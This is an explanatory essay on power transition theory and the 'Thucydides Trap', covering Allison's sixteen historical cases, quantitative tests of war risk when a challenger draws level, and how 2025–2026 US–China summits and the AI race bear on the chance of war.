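# Power transitions, great-power war and the US–China contest over AI

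## Rising powers, base rates and the US–China contest over AI

A power transition is a period in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes the leading one. Political scientists have studied such periods since the 1950s because some of the most destructive wars on record began during them. Today most of the interest is in the United States and China. China's economy and armed forces have grown fast for four decades, the two governments disagree over Taiwan, and companies in the two countries build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the chance of war between them by counting how often earlier pairs of rising and leading states fought.

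### Forecasting from past cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how likely a river is to flood a town next spring. The river flooded in 5 of the past 50 springs, so the base rate is 10 per cent, a sensible first guess before anyone looks at the weather. If this winter was snowy, the forecaster could instead count only the 10 springs that followed a snowy winter. The river flooded in 3 of those, which gives an estimate of 30 per cent. The narrower reference class fits the case better, but it has so few cases that one flood more or fewer would change the estimate by 10 percentage points.

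The same difficulty is greater in forecasts of great-power war. There are few cases to begin with, and limiting them to pairs of states that closely resemble the United States and China leaves even fewer.

A base rate also depends on the period it covers. The 10 per cent above is the chance of a flood in a single spring, which implies a chance of at least one flood in ten springs of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Tallies of rising powers usually give the share of whole episodes, some of them a century long, that contained a war. To convert this share into a chance for next year, a forecaster also needs to know how long the episodes lasted. The yearly figure is the hazard rate, the chance that war begins in a given year if it has not begun already.

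### Great powers, hegemons and wars

A great power is one of the few strongest states of its time, able to fight any other state in a major war. A hegemon is the leading state in an international system and shapes its rules; the usual example is the United States after 1945. Parity means that two states are roughly equal in power, and scholars often define it as having 80 to 120 per cent of the rival's strength. Under a strict definition, a power transition requires the challenger to at least reach parity. Many authors use a looser definition that includes any rising state that alarms a stronger one, which changes the list of cases and therefore the base rate.

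"War" also needs a definition. Correlates of War, the standard academic dataset of wars since 1816, counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, when both states had nuclear weapons, but too few soldiers died for the clash to count. The Korean War does count, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in it from late 1950, so the dataset already includes one war between the United States and China.

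The threshold sets only a minimum death toll, so a war that killed 1,500 soldiers counts the same as the Second World War. A forecast of "war" built on such data therefore covers both a naval battle off Taiwan with a thousand dead and a nuclear exchange, and a reader who thinks only of nuclear war will misread the forecast.

### From Thucydides to the "Thucydides Trap"

The idea that a shift in power leads to war is much older than the statistics. Thucydides, an Athenian general and historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BCE), thought its truest cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this raised in Sparta. In Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, these "made war inevitable", though scholars dispute how to read the sentence.

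The political scientist A. F. K. Organski gave the idea its modern form in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that war is less likely while the leading state is far ahead, because it has little need to fight and its rivals have little hope of winning. The danger comes when industrial growth brings a dissatisfied challenger close to the leader's strength. This was nearly the reverse of a common view at the time, that peace depends on a balance of power in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. Organski already expected China to become the most powerful state in the world eventually.

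Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) added an explanation of why the leader and the challenger fight. A hegemon sets the rules on territory and trade when it is at its strongest. States then grow at different speeds, and the hegemon's costs of defending the order rise while its share of the world's wealth falls. After some decades, the rules still reflect the old distribution of power, and the rising state wants to change them. Typically, the dispute has been settled by what Gilpin called hegemonic war, a war over who will govern the system, after which the winner writes new rules. Gilpin allowed that a hegemon could instead cut its commitments or make concessions.

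The word "trap" comes from a lecture that the novelist Herman Wouk gave at the US Naval War College in April 1980. He compared the Cold War to the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, two allies who fell out after defeating Persia, and asked how the world could break out of "this Thucydidean trap" now that the superpowers had nuclear weapons.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, revived the phrase in the *Financial Times* in August 2012 and narrowed its meaning. Wouk had used it for the old habit rival powers have of going to war with each other, while Allison uses it for the stress that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison's 2017 book *Destined for War*, with its claim that twelve of sixteen such rivalries ended in war, helped popularize the phrase. Despite the title, Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable.

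### Xi, Trump and the trap in 2026

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for more than a decade. In Seattle in 2015, he said that no such trap existed, but that great powers could create one for themselves by repeatedly miscalculating.

At the start of talks in Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi asked US President Donald Trump whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" and create a new model of relations between major countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), a transcript of the opening remarks, shows that Trump praised Xi, the children at the welcoming ceremony and the American business leaders in the delegation, but did not answer the question. *Trump responds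 to Xi's 'Thucydides Trap' comment about America's decline* (Farrow and Fishel, 2026) reports that later that day Trump addressed the idea of the United States as a declining nation and said the decline took place under Joe Biden. The response is understandable, since in Allison's version of the trap the established power is the one at risk of displacement.

The two governments did agree on a formula, a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs takes this to mean mainly cooperation, with competition "within proper limits" and manageable differences. Xi also warned that mishandling Taiwan could bring "clashes and even conflicts". The White House interpreted the formula differently. Liu compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the American one presented a package of practical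 deals and the Chinese one a doctrine.

The May meeting produced little on AI, and accounts of it partly conflict. The Chinese readout does not mention AI. Trump told reporters on the flight home that the two leaders had discussed AI "guardrails" and the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Asked which guardrails, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. But the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls had not been discussed, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US government had just cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not yet shipped them any. After the summit, China announced a bilateral dialogue on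 AI but gave no date, and the United States at first issued no matching statement.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more open about how safety and rivalry mix. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) reports him saying that the Americans would discuss guardrails because the Chinese had a very advanced AI industry but were "substantially behind us". IENE's *Trump Brought Top Ceos to Beijing but Few Big Deals Emerge* quotes him adding that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance".

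Xi returned the visit in September, and at the White House on the 24th he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." The sentence ends a passage on peaceful coexistence in *Full text* (2026), the version of the speech published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In the same passage, Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each country catches up with the other, rather than a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, and asked for better crisis communication between the two militaries. The opinion piece *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) called the remark about the trap perhaps the most consequential sentence of the visit, which may overstate its importance. A leader's use of the phrase doesn't show that the theory is right, and some critics suspect that Chinese state media favour the phrase because it encourages Americans to make room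 for China. Xi's remark does show that the historical argument has reached the people who would decide whether to go to war.

AI featured much more in the September talks than in May. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), which has the same title as its May readout. This time both governments announced results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

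Some commentators have likened the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

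The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. That account does not mention the Trap. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), published the same day.

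### Why AI makes the question pressing

Past power transitions were slow. The American economy outgrew Britain's in the 1870s, but Britain did not accept equality in battleships until 1922. Trade and industry shift power between states over decades, because a country has to build factories and train workers. AI might shift it faster, because new software can spread through an economy or an army more quickly than steelworks can be built, and AI may speed up the research that leads to better AI and weapons.

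Some invented numbers show how much the speed matters. Take a rising state with half the leader's strength, whose strength relative to the leader grows by a fraction *g* each year. The time it needs to reach a ratio *r* is

*t* = ln(*r* / 0.5) / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3 per cent a year, the challenger enters the parity band (80 per cent) after about 16 years, draws level after 23 and leaves the band (120 per cent) after 30. At 20 per cent a year, it enters after two and a half years and leaves before the end of the fifth year. The faster rate reduces the time the two governments spend near parity from about 14 years to about 2. They face fewer years at risk but also have much less time to adjust to each other, and the theories disagree about which matters more.

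AI could equally widen the existing gap. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and think the first state to have it might gain a decisive lead, a technological advantage large enough to impose its will on every rival. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, describes Chinese officials' worry that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. The same officials see AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as a chance to leapfrog the United States. CSIS finds that both governments want the best models in order to prevail but also fear what such models could do. It puts the American lead at months, which a single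 generation of models might erase or extend.

### The positions

Allison holds that most rivalries between a rising and a ruling power have ended in war, and that the United States and China will need unusual effort to avoid one. Power transition theorists, following Organski, think the risk is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state. Long-cycle theory holds that great wars over leadership of the international system recur roughly once a century. Proponents of the peaking-power thesis think a challenger is most dangerous when its growth stalls and its leaders expect decline. Bargaining theorists emphasize the speed of the shift in power, because a state that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement it makes now. Scholars of East Asia and other regions point to powers that rose without a war of transition, and doubt that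 a mostly European record applies elsewhere. Others argue that nuclear weapons have made great-power war so destructive that rates from before 1945 no longer apply.

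## Allison's claim: most power transitions have ended in war

Allison's figure of 12 wars in 16 rivalries comes from the Thucydides's Trap Project at Harvard's Belfer Center, which he used to direct. His team searched the past five hundred years for rising states that threatened to displace a major ruling power, and recorded whether the two sides fought. According to the Belfer Center's web page for his book *Destined for War*, "the most likely outcome is war" in this situation. An earlier tally, which Open to Debate still quotes, had 11 wars in 15 cases, or 73 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the later one.

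### How the team chose its cases

The researchers drew their cases from existing scholarship rather than building their own measure of power. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they began with standard histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and with the work of political scientists such as Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted every rivalry described there between a major ruling power and a rising one, then compared each with the leading specialist accounts. Where historians differed significantly, they used *The New Cambridge Modern History*, a multi-volume reference work, to settle the disagreement. They wanted to follow established judgements rather than make original ones.

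Allison's team studies whether war follows a rapid shift in the balance of power between a ruling state and a rival that could displace it. A state can rule a region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or a domain, as Britain did at sea in the nineteenth century. The team defines war as military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The study starts at the end of the fifteenth century, following Levy, who traces the modern system of states to that time.

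These rules follow the looser definition of a power transition, which does not require parity. The list includes the Cold War, for example, although the Soviet economy never caught up with the American one.

The team says it sought "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample, so the usual worries about selection bias do not arise. That defence works only if the list is complete. The researchers call the project a work in progress, and in a second phase they are looking for more cases, including regional contests and rivalries between lesser powers. They also concede that there is no agreed measure of national power, which leaves historians to judge what counts as "major" or "rapid". Even if the list is complete, it is short enough that recoding a single case would change the share of transitions that ended in war by about six percentage points.

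### The sixteen cases

The list below follows the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, except that it corrects an apparent error in the original, which sets the rivalry between the United States and Japan in Europe.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | Empire, trade | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Land | Habsburg–Valois Wars (1519–59) |
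| 16th–17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Land, sea | Ottoman–Habsburg wars (between 1526 and 1699) |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Land, sea | Thirty Years' War (Sweden's part, 1630–48) |
| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Empire, sea, trade | Anglo-Dutch Wars (1652–74) |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Empire, land | Four wars (between 1689 and 1763) |
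| Late 18th to early 19th century | Great Britain | France | Land, sea | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (1792–1815) |
| Mid-19th century | France (land), Britain (sea) | Russia | Empire, regional influence | Crimean War (1853–56) |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Land | Franco-Prussian War (1870–71) |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China, Russia | Japan | Land, sea | Wars with China (1894–95) and Russia (1904–05) |
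| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | World economy, sea | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Land, sea | First World War (1914–18) |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | Land, sea | Second World War (1939–45) |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Land, sea | Second World War (1941–45) |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | Global power | No war |
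| 1990s–present | Britain, France | Germany | Political influence | No war |

Nine of the first ten rivalries ended in war, but only three of the last six did, and both of those that began after 1945 have stayed peaceful. The overall figure of 75 per cent does not show this change. It is also the share of rivalries that ended in war, not the risk of war in a given year. Critics have disputed the choice of cases and the coding of several of them, as discussed in the section on coding.

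### How a shift in power leads to war

Allison's explanation starts with how each side sees itself. In The Diplomat (2017), he described a "rising power syndrome", in which a growing state thinks more of itself and wants more respect, and a "ruling power syndrome", in which an established state becomes fearful and insecure as it senses decline. The rising state feels entitled to a larger role, and the ruling state sees its demands for one as an attempt to displace it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Perspectives on China's Rise* (2018) lists interests, fear and honour as the three motives that Allison takes from Thucydides.

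In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a summary for a group of American foreign-policy specialists, Allison divides the causes differently, into material reality, psychology and politics. The material part is the actual change in strength. Psychology adds misperception, because once each government regards the other as an enemy, it interprets whatever the other does as hostile. Politics makes it hard to back down, because no leader wants a domestic rival to look tougher on national security. Under these conditions, a third party's provocation or an accident, which the two governments could normally manage, forces one of them to react and the other to respond.

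Allison's favourite illustration is Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany made half as much steel as Britain before 1870 and twice as much by 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted a navy to match, partly to earn British respect. British leaders thought the fleet was meant for war against them, so they built more ships and drew closer to France and Russia. Germany then felt encircled.

Germany also feared a rising power, Russia. Observers expected the Russian army to outnumber the German one three to one in 1917, and new railways had cut Russia's mobilization time to two weeks, whereas the German war plan assumed six. Many in Berlin therefore favoured a preventive war, one started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The assassination of an Austrian archduke in June 1914 set off the war.

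The mechanism doesn't determine which side attacks. After Bismarck provoked France, the ruling power, in 1870, France declared war on Prussia, partly to stop Prussia's rise. Japan, the rising power, attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil. Because either side can attack, Allison's account fits many different wars, but it is a poor guide to when, or over what, a particular rivalry will turn violent.

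### The four rivalries that stayed peaceful

Portugal and Spain came close to war in the 1490s, after Columbus's voyages gave Spain a claim to lands that Portugal considered its own. Pope Alexander VI drew a line through the Atlantic to divide new discoveries. Portugal rejected it, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 the two crowns moved the line west. Neither was in a good position to fight, since Spain had only just conquered Granada and both remembered an inconclusive war in the 1470s. The Belfer Center team gives more weight to the Pope, because he could excommunicate a Catholic monarch and both crowns cared more about their legitimacy than about the balance of power.

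Britain gave way to the United States. In 1895, a dispute over Venezuela's border caused panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and a few weeks later the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, called a future war with America "something more than a possibility". Over the next few years, Britain conceded territorial disputes in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. The Admiralty also quietly left the US Navy out when applying its rule that Britain must have as many battleships as the next two largest fleets combined.

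Britain had more dangerous rivals nearer home and could find no ally against the United States in the Western Hemisphere. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power "to manageable proportions". Allison concludes that the British learned to distinguish vital interests from merely vested ones. Britain benefited from the concessions in the First World War, when American loans, and later American troops, helped defeat Germany.

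The Harvard team lists several explanations for why the Cold War did not lead to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction. Others point to the distance between the two countries, to reconnaissance that reduced misunderstandings, or to limits that both sides observed while they competed through proxy wars, coups and espionage. From 1972, arms control talks also built some trust. Allison sums up how the two sides managed their rivalry in five words: caution, communication, constraints, compromise and cooperation. Compromise could be ugly, as when the United States tolerated Soviet rule over Eastern Europe for decades.

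German reunification alarmed Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand in 1989 and 1990, but Germany became Europe's leading economic and political power without a war. The team attributes this mainly to German leaders, who bound their country to European institutions and chose not to build armed forces in proportion to its wealth. It accepts that the American military presence in Europe made this choice easier.

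These reasons apply unevenly to the United States and China. No pope has authority over both governments, and China is expanding its armed forces. Britain could yield to a distant power because a nearer one worried it more, but China is the rival that worries Washington most. The Cold War is the closest match because nuclear weapons would again make war ruinous for both sides. Allison takes most of his practical advice from it.

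### What Allison concludes about the United States and China

Allison thinks confrontation between the two countries is inevitable but war is not. As China grows, he expects it to encroach on positions that Americans regard as theirs, and he expects Americans of both parties to push back. He warns that if the two governments settle for "statecraft as usual", they should expect "history as usual", which could mean a third world war. He offers the four peaceful cases as proof that leaders can avoid war, and says he wrote the book to prevent a war, not to predict one. Some years after finishing it, he had found nine possible "avenues of escape" but was not ready to fully endorse any. He also named ways he could be wrong, including a sharp slowdown in China's growth.

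Allison also says that the case file is meant for studying how such rivalries work, not for statistical analysis. But the project's headline presents war in twelve of sixteen cases as evidence that war is the most likely outcome. His stated purpose therefore doesn't support using 75 per cent as the chance of war between the United States and China, although his publicity encourages forecasters to do so.

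By early 2026 Allison sounded more hopeful. Xu (2026), in *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, reports that at Davos that January he repeated that a rapid shift in power most often ends in war, compared the present to the years 1910 to 1914 and named Taiwan as the most likely trigger. But he also thought the trade fight of 2025 had taught each government that the other could do it serious harm. The United States had imposed tariffs of 145 per cent, and China had tightened its control of rare earths, which American industry needs. He called this mutual deterrence and said that it steadied the relationship, though he did not consider it desirable. If he were betting, he said, the outcome was "slightly more likely to be positive".

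### How the claim reached officials

Allison has taken the argument to policymakers himself, giving the Senate Armed Services Committee a presentation in 2015 on how far power had shifted towards China. The US government first formally acknowledged great-power competition in its National Security Strategy of 2017, the year his book appeared, according to Lynch (2026) in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, a volume from the US National Defense University. The tally also circulated in security commentary. RealClearWorld's *Be Ready to Fight* (2018) quotes Allison's finding that twelve of sixteen cases ended in war, along with his warning that peace, where it held, took "huge, painful adjustments".

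De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap*, calls the trap China's favourite Greek reference for relations with the United States. According to *高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), Xi met the Russian and American leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and again rejected the idea that the trap was fate, saying that the outcome depended on what the major powers chose.

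The rest of that article gives the views of Gao Zhikai, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank. Gao objects that the wars Allison studied were all conventional, so the pattern cannot apply to two nuclear powers. He also thinks the book has persuaded much of the American government that war is coming, and that this belief makes it tempting to fight before China grows stronger. Gao may exaggerate one professor's influence, but the danger he describes is real under Allison's own theory, in which each side helps to produce hostility by expecting it.

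### Allison on AI

In *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, Allison (2020) treated AI as another field in which China was overtaking the United States. The National Interest also published the essay online as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* That August, Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, repeated the warning in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020). Allison predicted that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then catch up and quickly pass it. The prediction of a narrow lead has held up fairly well, but China has not caught up yet, if CSIS is right that the American lead is still a matter of months.

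Most of the essay's evidence was about the use of AI in mobile payments, facial recognition and drones, and about the quantity of Chinese data. Allison acknowledged that the United States would have the advantage if the decade's main advances came from research breakthroughs, and the large language models that followed were advances of that kind.

His more lasting point concerns deterrence. In the Cold War, the superpowers' nuclear arsenals reached a plateau at which each side could survive an attack and still destroy the other, so neither gained much by racing further ahead. Allison wrote that he could not identify "any analogous plateau" in AI. He quoted Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, who expected the first country to harness AI to have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years. If both governments believe this, each has reason to fear coming second and cannot safely stop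 at any level of capability.

Allison advised the United States to compete hard with China and cooperate with it at the same time. He called the race one that the United States "can and must win", but he also wanted the two countries to explore limits on it, much as the Cold War superpowers had agreed on hotlines and arms control. These aims conflict, because an essay meant to "sound an alarm" about a rising rival adds to the fear that, in his theory, makes ruling powers dangerous.

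Allison's later writing leans further towards cooperation. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Kissinger and Allison called on America and China to work together to avert catastrophe, and asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents on which the present order rests. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) acknowledged that no one knows how likely the risks are or what to do about them, and recommended the history of nuclear weapons as the closest guide.

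The question about deterrents matters most for Allison's forecast. He was more hopeful in 2026 because of mutual deterrence, which depends on the United States and China each being able to hurt the other badly. If a lead in AI let one of them escape that threat, it would remove the main thing that Allison now thinks is steadying the rivalry.

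## Power transition theory: war risk peaks when a dissatisfied challenger draws level

Every case on Allison's list involves a rising power, so the list cannot show whether rising powers make war more likely. To judge that, a forecaster also needs to know how often great powers fought when neither was catching up with the other. Power transition theorists make this comparison. They measure national strength with statistics, whereas Allison's team relied on historians' judgement. They are also more definite about timing. They hold that the danger is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the existing order draws level with the state that leads it.

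### Why equality is dangerous

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top, the other great powers just below it and weaker states further down. Organski and Kugler based the first test of the theory on this picture in *The War Ledger* (1980).

Powerful states differ in how much they gain from the international system. The dominant nation and its supporters divide the benefits while other countries are still weak. A country that grows strong later had no part in that division, and the older powers rarely offer it more than a small share of what they have. Organski called such a country dissatisfied. Other great powers are satisfied, as Britain was under American leadership after 1945, and their growth worries the leader much less.

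Organski thought that states gain power mainly from within, as they industrialize and as their governments get better at taxing and mobilizing their people. Balance-of-power theorists, by contrast, treat each state's own resources as almost fixed, so in their view a government that wants more power has to win allies or break up its rival's alliances. In Organski's account, large countries industrialize and strengthen their governments at different times, so a late starter can pass an early one whatever alliances the early one makes. Organski and Kugler found that even the losers of major wars needed less than two decades to return to where they would have been without the war. If that is right, a leading state that fights to hold down a challenger can delay being overtaken by some years but cannot prevent it.

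The two schools also disagree about who attacks. On the balance-of-power view, a state attacks when it is confident of winning, so the stronger side is the aggressor and equality keeps both sides cautious. Organski expected the weaker, rising state to attack when the two were nearly equal in power.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a challenger values rewriting the rules at 100, and a war would do it damage worth 30 whether it wins or loses. With a 20 per cent chance of victory, it can expect 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10 from fighting, so it keeps the peace. At parity its chance is 50 per cent, and it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. But a challenger that is fairly content with the rules, and values changing them at only 40, would still expect to end up worse off by fighting at parity (0.5 × 40 − 30 = −10). In this reasoning, war requires both near-equality and dissatisfaction.

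The same arithmetic is a problem for the theory. A challenger would do better still by waiting until it was clearly stronger than the leader, so it isn't obvious why it would fight at parity.

### Wars between great powers

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on data from about 1860 to 1975, divided into periods of roughly twenty years. They measured power by gross national product, a country's total economic output. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output, and recorded an overtaking if the faster-growing state passed the other during the period. Their main test covered only the most serious wars, such as the two world wars, and only "contenders", the strongest state and those close enough to challenge it.

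Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised "very serious objections" to this procedure in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* and repeated the test with a different index of national capabilities. They covered 1816 to 1975, counted every war with a great power on each side, and tested all pairs of great powers as well as the three or four strongest states. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) gives the full counts. The table shows the number of pairs that went to war in each group.

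| Test | Unequal | Equal, no overtaking | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler, contenders | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Houweling and Siccama, strongest states | 2 of 12 | 1 of 7 | 8 of 17 |
| Houweling and Siccama, all great powers | 17 of 75 | 4 of 18 | 12 of 26 |

In all three rows, about half the overtaking pairs fought. In the last row, 46 per cent of overtaking pairs fought, compared with 23 per cent of the remaining pairs (21 of 93), so overtaking pairs were twice as likely to fight. Among the strongest states, they were three times as likely to fight as the other pairs.

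Great powers of similar strength fought no more often than unequal ones (22 against 23 per cent) unless one overtook the other. This fits the claim that transitions are dangerous, but not the simpler claim that parity is. Many summaries of the theory conflate the two.

These are shares of twenty-year periods. If the risk was the same every year, a 46 per cent chance of war over twenty years means an annual risk of 1 − 0.54^(1/20), or about 3 per cent, compared with about 1.3 per cent for the other pairs. A forecaster who took these figures at face value would add 1 or 2 percentage points a year for an overtaking, and would still expect most such pairs to avoid war for a decade.

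The evidence is thinner than these counts suggest. Among the strongest states, the eight overtaking pairs that fought did so in only five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. A world war adds several pairs to the table.

The Korean War is an odd case. Houweling and Siccama count a state as overtaking an existing great power if it joins the group with a higher score. China joined in 1950, the year its troops first fought Americans in Korea, and their tables appear to include the two countries as an overtaking pair, although the American economy was several times larger. Among the strongest states, moving this pair out of the overtaking group would reduce the war risk of overtaking pairs from three times that of other pairs to about twice (7 of 16 overtaking pairs compared with 4 of 20 others).

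The long periods also hide the order of events. A war early in a period can come before the overtaking, and may even cause it, since defeat weakens the loser. Houweling and Siccama accept that they had no theoretical reason for choosing twenty years, and they call the design "rather primitive".

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubt that war is especially likely when a challenger overtakes its rival. In their mathematical model of a rising and a declining state, an expected shift in strength has the same effect on the rising state's demands whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's power. The rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, dislikes the status quo and expects war to do it little harm. Their statistical analysis also led them to count the support of allies as part of a state's strength. A declining state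 often looks for allies, so the challenger may not overtake it until years after passing it in domestic resources.

Kim and Morrow also reject Organski's explanation of great wars. They argue that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so a huge store of grievances should deter war. They think transitions lead to small wars, which become large when other powers join in. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Houweling and Siccama reach a similar view from their own data. In 1875, Britain and Russia together warned Germany against another war with France, but in July 1914 Britain waited, and no other state was strong enough to contain the fighting.

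### Every pair of states

Most later studies cover all pairs of states, not just great powers, and usually count in dyad-years (one pair of states observed for one year). Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) found that about 85 wars began in some 200,000 dyad-years from 1816 to 1965, so a pair's baseline chance of war was roughly 4 in 10,000 a year. The yearly figure of 1.3 per cent for great powers that were not overtaking each other is about thirty times higher, partly because Houweling and Siccama include every pair of great-power opponents in the world wars.

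Bremer compared seven conditions that might make a pair of states more likely to go to war. *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)* (Ray 2005) summarizes his results. Similarity in power had the weakest link to war when Bremer tested each condition separately, and ranked fifth when he combined them. Sharing a border, or being close by sea, ranked first every time. The ranking is fragile, because several conditions changed rank when Bremer added another in 1993, which was whether the international system had a leading power at the time.

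Ray also tabulated twelve later studies, most of them about militarized disputes, which include threats and clashes short of war. Most of the studies found less conflict where the gap in power was wider, though two found no clear relationship and one found the reverse. These results mostly support Organski over balance-of-power theory, but Ray warns that such models contain so many control variables that no one can tell which of them produces a given result.

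Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, offers a different explanation for the link between equal strength and conflict. Most states' relative strength changes little over time, and states have tended to become independent in regional clusters. Neighbours that became independent together are often similar in strength and also have new borders to dispute. Equal strength might therefore be correlated with conflict without causing it. This objection is weaker for the United States and China, which are not neighbours and whose relative strength has changed a great deal.

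Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* separates the effect of the power gap between two states from the effect of their size. Pairs of states with unequal power are less prone to conflict, but powerful states get into more conflicts whoever they face, because they have more means and more reasons to fight. A leading state that grows to stay ahead of a challenger therefore lowers the risk of conflict by widening the gap, but also raises it by becoming more powerful.

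Williams's *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, is one of the most recent tests. It covers 1816 to 2014 and measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which combines a state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Williams found that the stronger state in a pair started confrontations more often, as balance-of-power theorists expect, but that unequal pairs had fewer confrontations overall, as Organski expected.

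Williams says he does not know why the results differ. They are compatible, however, because stronger states could start most confrontations even if evenly matched pairs have more of them in total. In that case Organski would be right that conflict is more likely between equals, but wrong that the weaker side usually starts it.

The effect Williams finds is also very small. His estimates imply that doubling a state's strength relative to another's raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6 per cent, whereas being neighbours multiplies those odds by 23.

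However, averages over all pairs of states may understate the effect on the pairs most likely to fight. Beck, King and Zeng, in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, suggest that the causes of conflict have tiny effects on most pairs, which had almost no prospect of fighting anyway, and large effects on the few already at high risk. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, would not go to war even if they were equal in power. The United States and China are among the pairs at risk, so the great-power tests are a better guide for them than Williams's 6 per cent, even though those tests cover few wars.

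### Measuring dissatisfaction

Many of these tests measure strength but not satisfaction, which leaves out half the theory. Researchers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so they look for signs of it in what states do.

One common measure of satisfaction compares the challenger's alliances with those of the dominant state. Researchers record what kind of treaty each has with every other state, and count the challenger as satisfied if the two sets of treaties are similar. The measure works badly for states with few allies. The United States had no formal military alliance for most of the nineteenth century, so researchers can learn little from its treaties about what it thought of British leadership.

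Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner used arms build-ups instead in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996). They reasoned that a state preparing to overturn the order will increase its military spending unusually fast. They found that war was most likely when a challenger was near parity and arming faster than the dominant state, both among the great powers and in South America.

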